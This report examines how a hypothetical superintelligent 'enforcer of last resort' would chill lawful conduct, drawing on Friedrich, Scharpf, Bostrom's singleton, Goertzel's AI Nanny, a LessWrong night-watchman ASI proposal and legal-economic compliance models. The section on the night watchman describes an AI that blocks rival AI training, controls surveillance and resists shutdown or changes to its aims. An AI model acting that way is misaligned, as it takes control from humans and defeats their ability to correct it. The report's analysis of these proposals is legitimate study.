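# The shadow of hierarchy under a global enforcer of last resort

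## What the shadow of hierarchy is, and what a global enforcer of last resort would be

In political science, the shadow of hierarchy is the effect that a higher authority has on people's conduct because it could step in, whether or not it ever does. For example, an industry association may write its own recycling rules because it expects the government to pass a law if it doesn't, and a regional government may drop a tax plan because it expects a national court to strike it down. In most research on the subject, the authority is a state or the European Union.

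A smaller and more speculative body of writing is about whether an AI system could one day hold a similar position over the whole world. The system is usually a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Its task would be to prevent catastrophes such as a world war or an engineered pandemic, and otherwise to leave people alone. It would be a backstop enforcer, an authority that lets others decide and intervenes only when somebody has crossed a specified limit or is about to. The strength of its shadow would determine whether the governments, firms and researchers below it were free in practice, or held back so much that they were only formally free.

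### Influence without a visible act

Carl Friedrich, a German-American political scientist, described the mechanism behind the shadow of hierarchy in the 1930s, before the phrase existed. He called it the rule of anticipated reactions, and his *Man and His Government* (1963) discusses it in the same chapter as influence. He held that most influence changes what people do without any outward sign of change. The person under influence guesses how the other side would react and adjusts beforehand.

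Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, one of the Office's permanent officials, could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe was wrong to count only reversals. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they guessed well, they seldom had to retreat. The gravest case of such anticipation came before the First World War. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would not say clearly that Britain would fight beside France and Russia, because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it said so. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called that hesitation a major cause of the war.

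Friedrich formally states the rule as a method for detecting influence. If a group has forced a government to reverse even one decision, it probably also influences many decisions that were never reversed. Because the method needs one reversal to start from, it is hard to apply to an enforcer that never has to act. Friedrich also noticed that this kind of constraint almost always looks like consent.

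The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf applied the idea to bargaining in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* ("The state's capacity to act at the end of the twentieth century") (1991). He argued that modern states negotiate with industries, unions and one another far more than they command. Domestically, though, they often negotiate in the shadow of hierarchy. The state could decide alone if it had to, but it wants an agreement, either for political reasons or because it lacks information. The possibility of an imposed decision changes the talks even when everyone, including the state, would prefer a deal. Stubbornness no longer helps, constructive proposals have more influence, and the parties reach agreement with less effort. Scharpf cites the European Community's councils of ministers, which kept voting unanimously after the rules allowed them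 to decide by qualified majority, but reached agreement faster.

The shadow is benign in that case, but in his early work on ministries Scharpf had also found a form of mutual adjustment of more doubtful value. Departments limited new initiatives to options that disturbed no other department's established position, a practice he called negative coordination. It saved a great deal of negotiation but did little for innovation. *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (Scharpf 1993) argues that this restraint depends on a standing structure around the negotiators, either a hierarchy or a network of lasting relationships.

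Later researchers commonly use a broader definition. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) use "hierarchy" for the legislative and executive decisions by which governments steer, and they count inducements as well as threats as part of its shadow. In the standard case, legislators threaten an adverse law unless firms change their behaviour. A firm's response depends on how likely the legislators are to act, and in what way. The authority may initiate self-regulation, accompany it, or serve as a backstop in case it fails. The studies they introduce, including one by Héritier and Sandra Eckert on the paper and plastics industries, are mainly about whether self-regulation achieves anything without such a threat.

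Most of this literature, then, is about shadows that are too weak. In *Governance Without Government*, Tanja Börzel asks how much statehood is needed to cast a credible one. *Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse 2010) examines places whose institutions are too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. World politics has a related weakness, since governments make more and more common rules that no central power can enforce. Few people would doubt a superintelligent enforcer's ability to act, but they would be uncertain about exactly where it would do so. Scharpf gives a lack of information as one reason for the state to hold back. The enforcer would not have that reason, so its restraint would have to come from its instructions.

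### Singleton, nanny, night watchman

The general category is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic might qualify, as might a world dictatorship or a machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart it. A singleton could solve problems that rival powers cannot solve among themselves, and Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first. But nothing outside it would correct its failures, whereas when an ordinary state goes bad, people emigrate, neighbours overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform.

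Bostrom warns against picturing the machine version as a giant bureaucracy that meddles and grows. It might be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", he writes, and merely enforce certain background conditions such as security. Such an enforcer would cast a shadow only if people knew it existed, because otherwise they could not anticipate its reactions. If they knew about it but never met it, they would be in the position of Crowe's colleagues, and its influence could be very large while daily life showed no sign of it. Nearly all the more detailed proposals imply this situation, because they call for humanity, or at least its governments, to agree to the enforcer and to know what it is for.

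*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), describes one such enforcer. It would be smarter than people by about as much as people are smarter than apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world, and would control a massive force of robots. It would also be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its job would be to keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out what it wanted from more advanced AI, and it would have to cede control to a more intelligent system within 200 years. Goertzel called it a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

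The Nanny has a wide mandate. It is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. But it should not rewrite its goals, rapidly change its own intelligence, or do anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. For a scientist deciding whether to start a research programme, the risk of being stopped would depend on the Nanny's forecast of where the research leads and on whether a strong majority would oppose stopping it, though nobody would hold a vote to find out. Goertzel concedes that imprecise goals are a tough problem without a perfect solution. His remedy is to give the Nanny the further goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread the others.

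A later proposal begins from a much shorter list. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is a post on the online forum LessWrong by a researcher in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people against violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. The proposal is for a situation in which the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, it is a year or two away, and researchers have broadly solved alignment. The great powers would then negotiate a text of the night watchman's duties, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty, and check that its training followed that text.

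The night watchman's first duty is to stop large-scale aggression and catastrophe, such as the invasion of a sovereign state, a genocide or a terrorist's release of a virus. National police would still handle individual murders. In one example, the system sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It tells Russia that it has noticed and adds, "You won't succeed, because I'm way more powerful than you." A rational government would back off at that point. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

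A warning of this kind weakens the shadow somewhat, because it lets a government learn where the limit is before it loses any equipment. Governments still have a reason to guess the limit in advance, because one that has already mobilised an army has spent the money and risked humiliation in front of its neighbours. After the first such episode, other governments would probably work out the limit for themselves, and warnings would become rare.

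Besides preventing invasion and bioterror, the night watchman would have to deal with rival AI systems, because another superintelligence would be the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace. It would stop training runs that might produce one, or audit the systems to make sure they wouldn't do anything it was meant to prevent. It would also keep improving itself so that others could safely build more capable systems. It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed procedures fixed in advance.

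The night watchman would also stop premature claims in space. If Singapore traded natural resources or money for a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman would halt the probes, on the grounds that present governments cannot speak for future people and do not understand how much they are signing away. It would guard against other kinds of lock-in, which are arrangements made early in the age of superintelligence that nobody could later undo. The main example is AI-enforced authoritarian rule. Finally, it would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. For example, the United States might threaten to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal.

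Some of these duties are much clearer than others about what they forbid. A general knows whether his army has crossed a border, but a trade negotiator has a harder time telling pressure from extortion. One reader of the post objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side. The author expects such disputes and suggests that a panel or the system itself could resolve them.

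Even a narrow mandate, with everything after bioterror removed, would have to keep the duty to prevent rivals, because an enforcer of last resort cannot keep the peace once something stronger exists. For the same reason, this power comes first in Bostrom's definition, and Goertzel's Nanny has it too. This duty extends a mandate about war and plague to AI companies and university laboratories that have nothing to do with either.

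The need for surveillance has a similar effect. The night watchman's surveillance is supposed to be minimally intrusive, but somebody preparing a virus is harder to see than an army on the move. One reader suggested that an AI inspector could erase whatever it learned outside its brief, which a human inspector cannot do. Another replied that people by default distrust any promise to search only for bioweapons. If so, people may behave as though the system were looking for more than its mandate lists.

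In the same discussion, one reader raised an objection that echoes Scharpf. The reader argued that war shapes dealings between states today because it is available as a last resort, and that if the night watchman bans it, every negotiation will depend on whatever the new last resort is. The enforcer would thus alter the terms of agreements on trade, borders and resources that it took no part in, and some powers might be worse off than without it. Another reader doubted that anything could be in charge of the world and also be as relaxed about it as the proposal requires, which is close to the old objection in political philosophy that even a kind master is still a master.

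### What a quiet record would leave open

The rarity of a night watchman's interventions does not measure its influence. Suppose that it existed and that in its first thirty years it issued one warning and destroyed no weapons. Perhaps no other government had wanted a war. Perhaps several had wanted one but were deterred. Or perhaps governments had also given up military exercises, arms purchases and hard bargaining that the mandate allowed, because none wanted to test how the system would respond. The number of interventions would be the same in all three cases.

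A better measure is the restraint gap, the distance between the point at which an actor stops and the line at which the enforcer would actually intervene. That line may differ from the one the enforcer's mandate appears to state. If the enforcer would halt an AI training run at a certain amount of computation and a company never uses more than a tenth of that amount, the gap is the remaining nine-tenths.

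The gap could differ for the three groups below the enforcer. Governments can use their armies, diplomats and intelligence services to test where the line is, and they would have helped write the mandate. Firms would weigh the cost of a halted project against the profit from a finished one, and their lawyers and investors might prefer to stay well clear of the line. A researcher in virology or machine learning is least able to find out where the line is and can usually switch to a safer topic without anyone noticing.

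Restraint could also be too weak, about right or excessive. The right amount would sometimes include a safety margin, since a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses ought to leave room for accidents. Restraint would be excessive if people gave up permitted and worthwhile conduct for fear of sanctions or of being watched, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Enough of this would leave people with only nominal autonomy, a formal right to decide that they do not in practice use against what they expect the authority to want. People with substantive autonomy can and do use that right, including in ways the authority would dislike.

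Or people could take too little care because they counted on the enforcer to avert the worst, which economists call moral hazard. A laboratory might skimp on containment if it believed the enforcer would catch any virus that escaped. One organisation could make both mistakes at once. For example, a company might avoid a harmless line of AI research out of caution, but spend too little on guarding its models against theft because it trusted the enforcer to deal with the thieves.

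No such enforcer exists, so this report argues by analogy from weaker authorities and the people who live under them. It starts with formal models, then covers experiments and statistical studies, cases from industry and legislatures, and surveys and censorship records. After that come the histories of Finland, of states near the nuclear threshold, and of American cryptography, followed by legal devices that make enforcement more predictable and philosophical work on autonomy.

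## Why actors stop short of an uncertain boundary

An actor who knows where a limit lies can go up to it. One who has to guess will often stop early, which leaves a restraint gap. But uncertainty can also make actors bolder, because one who risks going too far may turn out to have stayed within the limit. Economists of law have modeled when each happens.

### The two effects of an uncertain standard

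John Calfee and Richard Craswell introduced the model in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and treated it more formally in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The derivation is in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. A higher risk of fire lets the railway run more trains or spend less on spark arresters, but its neighbours lose. If the risk exceeds the legal standard, the railway must pay for all the expected damage. Suppose the courts set the standard at the best level for society, where a little more risk would cost the neighbours exactly what it earned the railway. A railway that knows the standard will choose exactly that level, because less risk would reduce its profit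 without reducing what it owes, and more risk would make it pay damages greater than the extra profit.

Now suppose the railway knows only the odds. Let B(x) be its gain, L(x) the damage and F(x) the chance that the court will set the standard below x, which is also the chance that the railway will have to pay. Its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the socially best level of x, its incentive to take slightly more risk is

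[1 − F(x)] · L′(x) − F′(x) · L(x)

where the prime marks how fast a quantity rises with x. If the result is positive, the railway will take too much risk, and if it is negative, too little.

The term before the minus sign is the incentive to under-comply. The railway has a 1 − F(x) chance of paying nothing, so it ignores that share of any extra damage. The term after the minus sign is the incentive to over-comply. Taking slightly more care lowers the chance of having to pay at all, which is worth a lot if the whole bill is large.

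Actors stop short of an uncertain boundary when the penalty for a slight breach is large and a small step back greatly reduces their chance of being penalised. They overstep when that penalty is small or when their conduct barely changes the odds. Calfee and Craswell show that actors can be over-cautious even when courts are unbiased. In their example of a railway, each accident does a fixed amount of damage and the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. The railway is still over-cautious unless the best level of risk is close to zero.

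The result depends on a jump in the penalty at the line. If violators were liable only for the damage beyond what the law allowed, the penalty for a slight breach would be tiny, actors would have no reason to over-comply, and uncertainty could only make them less careful. An enforcer that shut down a whole research programme the moment it crossed the line would create a large jump. The night watchman's practice of warning governments first is closer to a gradual penalty, since a government can keep advancing until it is warned.

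### A laboratory below the line

The simplest case is a fixed penalty. Suppose a laboratory chooses the scale of its research, x, from 0 to 100, and gains x. It believes that the enforcer's line is probably near 60, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 60 and standard deviation s. If it crosses the line it loses D, however small the breach. Its expected payoff is

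x − D · Φ((x − 60)/s)

where Φ gives the chance that the line lies below x. The laboratory expands until one more unit of scale adds as much to the expected penalty as to the gain. This happens where φ(z) = s/D. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the laboratory's distance from 60, counted in standard deviations.

The bell curve has two sides, so the equation usually has two solutions, but the one above 60 is a low point in the laboratory's payoff. By then the laboratory has run most of the risk and would do better to keep going. So it either stops short of 60 or goes to 100.

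| Penalty D | Spread s | Where it stops | Chance of crossing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.3% | 53.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 39.6 | 2.1% | 35.5 |
| 200 | 30 | 18.0 | 8.1% | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 30.4 | 0.2% | 27.3 |
| 60 | 2 | 55.5 | 1.3% | 54.8 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 98% | 41.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | almost 100% | 80.0 |
| 200 | 90 | 100 | 67% | −34.3 |

If the line is at 60, the laboratory stops s · √(2 ln(0.4D/s)) short of it, where s is the spread of the laboratory's uncertainty about the line and D is the penalty. This restraint gap depends strongly on the spread and very weakly on the penalty. With a penalty of 200, the gap is about 5 when the laboratory has a good idea of where the line is, and 42 when it has a poor one. With a spread of 10, a tenfold increase in the penalty widens the gap only from about 20 to 30. With a spread of 2, even a penalty of two million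 would leave the laboratory at about 50.

A clear line would preserve most of the freedom below it even under an enforcer with overwhelming force, but this result relies on the thin tails of the bell curve, which make a line far from 60 almost impossible. Suppose instead that the laboratory has a one per cent doubt about whether the mandate means what it appears to mean, and that if it doesn't, the line could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each unit of scale then adds a one in ten thousand chance of the penalty. With D at 200, the expected penalty rises by 0.02 per unit, which the laboratory can ignore. With D at two million, it rises by 200 per unit, and the laboratory stops at 0. Small doubts about the enforcer's good faith can therefore matter more than the wording of the rule when the sanction is catastrophic.

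The rows that end at 100 have different explanations. With a penalty of 20, the laboratory would ignore even a line that it knew exactly, because it would earn 80 by ignoring it and 60 by respecting it. With a penalty of 60, it would respect a line that it knew, and it still stops at 55.5 when s is 2. When s is 20, uncertainty leads it to ignore the line. The best cautious plan is then to stop at 48, which carries a 27 per cent chance of the penalty and is worth only 31.5, while ignoring the line is worth 41.4.

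The last row is less convincing. At a spread of 90, a laboratory that chose a scale of 0 would still have a 25 per cent chance of crossing the line, which is odd if the enforcer leaves harmless people alone. All the laboratory's options also have a negative expected payoff, so it would leave the field rather than go to 100 if it could do so at no risk. Leaving is already the better choice once the spread passes about 31. Uncertainty therefore holds actors back only within a range. Beyond that range, they may ignore the line if the penalty is modest, or abandon the activity if the penalty is severe and they can safely leave.

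### Who bears the penalty

The table assumes that the laboratory considers only average outcomes. But most people would pay extra to avoid a large loss, and Calfee and Craswell show that such risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply. A more careful plan gives up a known amount of profit for a lower chance of disaster, much like paying an insurance premium.

Organisations add another distortion, because the person who decides may not share the gain. A safety officer might bear the full loss from a breach, through dismissal or prosecution, but receive only a tenth of the benefit from the research. Relative to the gain, the penalty is then ten times larger for her than for the laboratory. With s at 10 and D at 200, she stops at 30.4, whereas the laboratory would stop at 39.6. A founder who kept all the gain and bore a tenth of the loss would go to 100. The same mandate could therefore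 make universities timid and start-ups reckless. The best-known real example of the officer's position is doctors who order needless tests for fear of lawsuits, and statistical studies have examined how common they are.

All deterrence works through fear of a sanction, so it always discourages some lawful conduct near the boundary. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1978) argued that this chilling effect on speech becomes a special concern when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If silencing a lawful speaker is worse than letting an unlawful one go, the rules should lean towards letting people speak, even though more unlawful speech will get through.

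For an enforcer against catastrophe, the argument supports different margins for different parts of the mandate, so a single attitude towards error would be wrong for at least one of them. Wrongly permitting work that could release an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, so a large margin may be worth the lost research. But if a trade negotiator avoids hard bargaining in case the enforcer calls it extortion, or a university group drops a harmless machine-learning project, the loss is probably greater than the harm the extra margin prevents.

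### Judging conduct by its chance of being lawful

Calfee and Craswell measure behaviour against the best level for society, which is hard to do when nobody knows that level. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, the tax lawyer Alex Raskolnikov (2017) proposes measuring it instead by the chance that the authority would uphold what the actor did. In one of his examples, a company can sell a business tax-free only if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Nobody can say what percentage would be best for society, but the company's lawyers might say that the term most likely means 60 per cent and almost certainly something between 40 and 80. From this they can estimate the odds that the authority would uphold any given transfer.

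The conclusion about vagueness depends on the measure used. In one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations, which Raskolnikov reran, the socially best level is 500. With almost no uncertainty, the actor chooses 497. As the standard deviation grows, the choice falls to 407, then rises again, reaching 500 at a standard deviation of 400. By Calfee and Craswell's measure, the two extremes are about equally good. But the actor's chance of being found lawful falls steadily, from close to 100 per cent with almost no uncertainty to 50 per cent at a standard deviation of 400.

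The table above shows the same thing. As the spread grows from 2 to 30, the laboratory retreats from 54.6 to 18, but its chance of crossing the line still rises from 0.3 to 8 per cent, and its expected payoff falls almost to zero.

Raskolnikov concludes that many regulators misunderstand what vagueness does. The American tax and drug authorities have at times withheld guidance, believing that uncertainty frightens people into compliance. The US Supreme Court has taken a similar view, writing that unclear laws lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Raskolnikov argues that people may steer wider, but that this does not make them more likely to stay within the law. He relies on simulations, which he says are not a proof. The pattern held in most of the forty scenarios he checked, and where it reversed, the uncertainty was implausibly large, as in the last row of the table.

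His yardstick suits tax better than plague, however. It gives no credit for the smaller scale of the laboratory's work, only for the chance that the work is lawful. If the danger itself rises with x, an enforcer might prefer a laboratory at 18 with an 8 per cent risk of breach to one at 54.6 with almost none. (Other arguments for vagueness do not depend on fear at all, such as the worry that people will crowd up against a clear line.)

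Raskolnikov also describes how caution can fade when the authority does not intervene. Lawyers first advise that transferring 80 per cent of the assets should be enough. After some deals go unchallenged, they begin to treat 80 per cent as certain and to approve less. Their clients encourage this because weaker compliance is cheaper. The law has not changed, but deals that everyone regards as safe become steadily more likely to fail. Raskolnikov bases this account on his own years in practice and conversations with other lawyers, and calls it somewhat speculative. If an enforcer seldom intervened, companies and their lawyers would often have to interpret its silence, so the restraint gap might be widest in its first years.

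Tax practice offers some evidence of the size of the margin. According to Raskolnikov, public companies planning a tax-free reorganisation usually want an opinion that puts their chance of success at 65 per cent or more, and often at 85 to 95 per cent. They rarely go ahead on an opinion that only puts the odds above even. These companies leave a margin without insisting on certainty, but they usually stand to lose only a tax benefit. A company that could lose its whole business would presumably want better odds.

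Companies also appear willing to pay for clarity. Raskolnikov cites a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three-quarters said they would support paying more tax in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), explain why even a company indifferent to risk might prefer clarity. Complying by a wide margin earns no more than barely complying, while a serious breach often costs more than a slight one. Greater uncertainty makes both extremes more likely, so the company risks larger losses with no offsetting gain. However, they find that uncertainty can benefit companies that act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator.

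### Governments that hide or bargain

In both models the actor takes the line as given, and in the basic versions the authority sees everything. These assumptions roughly fit a university virology group but often don't fit a government.

If the enforcer catches only some breaches, the expected penalty falls in proportion to the chance of being caught. A laboratory that expects to be caught one time in ten treats a penalty of 200 as a penalty of 20, and goes to 100. Raskolnikov's model has the same threshold, and actors in it evade the law once the chance of detection falls below about 10 per cent. The usual remedy is to multiply the penalty to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. Raskolnikov accepts this for hidden conduct but warns against raising the penalty further to offset a vague rule, since that would turn an uncertain standard into a ban.

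Real taxpayers are more careful than Raskolnikov's model predicts. Many of them, including sophisticated ones, take fairly safe positions on items that the tax authority has well under a 10 per cent chance of examining, and Raskolnikov admits that his model cannot explain this. Governments might be similarly careful. A superintelligent enforcer with worldwide surveillance would presumably catch far more than one breach in ten, but in the model a government acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught. A government that wrongly believed it could hide a weapons programme would behave as if the penalty were small.

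Bargaining is a more serious problem for the model. Raskolnikov assumes that an actor's reading of the rule has no influence on the authority's reading, but notes that this is sometimes false. It would very likely be false for great powers that had negotiated the mandate and expected to be consulted about what it meant. Such a government might go to 65 to establish that 65 is allowed, because it valued the precedent more than the activity. It might also fear that restraint would become binding. If every government stayed at 40 for thirty years, an enforcer that relied on established practice might treat 40 as the limit.

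Governments also watch one another. When Calfee and Craswell extend their model to cases where the victim can also take precautions, they assume each side takes the other's conduct as fixed. But in an arms competition, the value of going further depends on what rivals do. If its rival stops at 40, a government may be content to stop there too, or it may see 50 as an easy advantage. Two hostile governments facing the same uncertain line could therefore stay well back for decades, or both could be testing it within a year.

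## Whether accurate enforcement removes the caution

The laboratory in the last section holds back because it doesn't know where the enforcer will step in and would lose a great deal by guessing wrong. A defender of the enforcer could reply that these are problems of human authorities. Inspectors make mistakes because they can't always tell vaccine research from weapons research. They intervene early because they may not get a second chance, and they punish because they often arrive after the harm. A superintelligent enforcer would make few mistakes. It could wait until the last safe moment to stop an experiment, then stop it without fining or imprisoning anyone. Scientists doing permitted work would have nothing to fear, so they wouldn't need a margin of safety.

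Accurate enforcement would remove the caution in an ideal case. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, imagines courts that always find the truth at no cost. Harmful acts would always bring the right sanction, and nobody would give up a harmless act for fear of being sanctioned by mistake. His article is mostly about why real courts should not simply get as close to that ideal as they can.

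### Fewer mistakes

An authority's mistakes weaken deterrence as well as frightening innocent people. Ivan Png and other economists show this with a model in which an actor simply chooses whether to comply, as Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains. Suppose the authority punishes a compliant actor with probability a and lets a violator go with probability b. The expected penalty is then aD for complying and (1 − b)D for violating, so the incentive to comply is

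(1 − a − b) · D

Both kinds of mistake reduce the penalty's deterrent effect. With a penalty D of 200 and error rates a of 10 per cent and b of 20 per cent, the effect falls from 200 to 140. A more accurate enforcer could therefore deter as much with a smaller penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse how error affects the best size of sanctions in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*.

As Schwartz notes, nobody in the yes-or-no model can comply by too wide a margin. But a real laboratory could drop a harmless project, and would do so if the expected penalty for an innocent actor, aD, exceeded the project's value. If the project is worth 15, the laboratory would tolerate a 7.5 per cent risk of mistaken punishment when the penalty is 200, but a risk of only about one in 130,000 when the penalty is two million. An enforcer with overwhelming sanctions would therefore need an extremely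 low error rate to reassure people.

The enforcer's error rate, like the number of its interventions, would be a poor measure of how much it frightened people. Kaplow points out that the surest way to minimise errors in court is to hold no trials, and that conduct outside the courtroom is what matters. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give people the best incentives even though it does not minimise expected error.

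Kaplow's main objection to pursuing accuracy for its own sake, developed in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994), is that accuracy guides conduct only so far as people can predict the finding when they act. A careless driver may know roughly the average harm an accident would do, but not whom the car would hit or what that person earns. Hiring experts to calculate the victim's lost wages exactly may matter to the victim, but it cannot make anyone drive more carefully. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, reach the same conclusion about injurers who don't know what harm they might cause.

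The laboratory's uncertainty has two parts. The enforcer may misapply its own mandate, and the laboratory may misjudge where a correct application would put the line. Suppose the enforcer's error has a spread of 6 and the laboratory's error a spread of 8. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add up to 100 (36 + 64), so the total spread is 10, as before. The penalty is again 200, and the line is probably near 60.

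| Enforcer's error | Laboratory's ignorance | Total spread | Where it stops | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 39.6 | 2.1% |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 42.8 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 46.4 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 36.6 | 2.6% |

The laboratory would gain only about three units from an enforcer that never made a mistake, but nearly seven from knowing exactly what the mandate required, even if the enforcer remained fallible. The split between 6 and 8 is invented, and if the two figures were swapped, the laboratory would gain more from accurate enforcement. But a superintelligent enforcer would presumably make few mistakes, so most of the remaining uncertainty would be the laboratory's own uncertainty about what the mandate required.

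Some people could rely on an accurate enforcer without understanding it. A government that has no plans to invade anyone knows what a correct finding would be, and doesn't need to know how the enforcer interprets troop movements. Kaplow accordingly concludes that more accurate findings of liability deter more harmful acts and discourage fewer harmless ones. A virologist is in a harder position because she may not know whether her experiment could produce a pandemic strain. If the enforcer understands her work much better than she does, her own belief that it is safe is weak evidence of what the enforcer will decide.

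She could pay to find out. In Kaplow's analysis, people do this when their project is valuable enough to be worth saving but not so valuable that they would go ahead whatever they learned. Cheaper advice would bring more of them into that group. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will plausibly do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Such a system might tell the virologist how the enforcer would respond, although it would have to predict a system much more capable than itself. (She could also ask the enforcer, if it gave rulings in advance.)

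The enforcer's greater ability could also make its decisions harder to predict. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents might reason in languages people cannot decipher, or produce laws that people cannot follow in practice. Suppose the enforcer replaced a simple test for dangerous experiments with a judgement that weighed thousands of details and was always right. If this removed the enforcer's error but increased the laboratory's ignorance from 8 to 12, the laboratory would retreat to 36.6, three units below where it stopped under the fallible enforcer (last row of the table).

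In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther criticises the hope that AI could perfect legal norms until every case had a single correct answer. Even if AI could do this, the answer would help the virologist only if she could work it out before the experiment.

### Blocking instead of punishing

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013) uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government measure that blocks an act rather than punishing it. Ordinary law tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, he writes, whereas an impossibility structure makes it so that they "can't". A red-light camera helps the police punish drivers who go through the light, while a device that applied the brakes would stop them from doing so. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, adds the examples of upload filters and a car that runs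 only if the driver is fit and sober.

Rich lists substantial benefits of blocking. There is no victim, nobody goes to prison, and the police don't have to decide whom to investigate, so race and politics can't influence that decision. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a wrongly halted experiment can often resume.

In the example, blocking helps the laboratory more than perfect accuracy does. Suppose the total spread is still 10 but the laboratory loses only its project if it crosses the line. Its expected payoff is then

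x · [1 − Φ((x − 60)/10)]

which is highest at about 47.7. The laboratory now accepts an 11 per cent chance of crossing, compared with 2 per cent under the penalty of 200. But it still stops about 12 units short of 60, because a block would cost it everything it had achieved up to that point. Removing the enforcer's errors as well would move it only to 48.8.

The gap disappears if the enforcer takes away only the excess, because the penalty no longer jumps at the line. Marcel Kahan's example, which Schwartz recounts, is a fence that protects people from cricket balls. A ten-foot fence is best for society, but the courts mistakenly demand eleven feet. If the owner must pay only for injuries that the extra foot would have prevented, he will still build the ten-foot fence, because the extra foot costs more than those injuries.

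A real block would usually take away more than the excess. A laboratory might have spent two years on equipment that was useless for anything else, and its staff might leave while the project was halted. Rich also notes that an accusation of attempting a crime can damage a person's reputation. If the enforcer blocked a virologist's experiment, her funders might conclude that she had nearly caused a pandemic, even if she had made an honest mistake about a technical limit. Confidential blocks would protect her better, but they would also keep other laboratories from learning what the enforcer would block.

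Blocking can also stop lawful conduct. A speed limit is a fairly easy rule to build into a car, but many offences depend on a person's intentions or on facts that a device cannot measure perfectly. Rich argues that designers must then let some offences through, stop some lawful acts, or both. Even a perfect speed limiter would hold back people who could safely drive faster. Under ordinary enforcement they can break the limit and risk a fine, for instance to reach a hospital, but the device would prevent this.

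People have sometimes resisted such devices even when the purpose was good. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a lock that prevented driving without a seat belt. Congress banned the requirement after a public outcry that included complaints about "Big Brotherism". Because the night watchman would resist unauthorised changes to its aims, mistakes in its original mandate could last much longer than the seat-belt requirement did.

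### The last safe moment

An enforcer that waits can gather more evidence and will stop fewer harmless projects. But one that forecasts well could see trouble coming sooner and might act on it.

Kaplow's analysis of permits, such as the approval of new drugs, suggests that even an accurate enforcer would often block harmless work. An authority ruling on a proposed act should compare the expected harm with the benefit. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, even a one in a million chance of it can justify a ban. An enforcer against pandemics might meet such ratios regularly, and would then block work that was almost certainly harmless. Better forecasts would help if they showed that the chance was zero. But the outcome of early research may depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, and then even an enforcer with excellent forecasts would have to choose between waiting and blocking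 the work.

Waiting is safe only if the enforcer can still stop the danger later. An army has to travel to the border, which gives the enforcer time to act. But a virus could escape from a laboratory in a single accident, and a powerful AI system might copy itself elsewhere soon after training. The last safe moment might then be when somebody orders the materials. Rich mentions that databases of consumer purchases could prevent people from buying the ingredients of methamphetamine or explosives. Many of those ingredients also have ordinary uses. For an enforcer against catastrophe, the equivalents would be synthetic DNA and advanced computer chips, and blocking them would affect many researchers who never intended to do anything close to what is forbidden.

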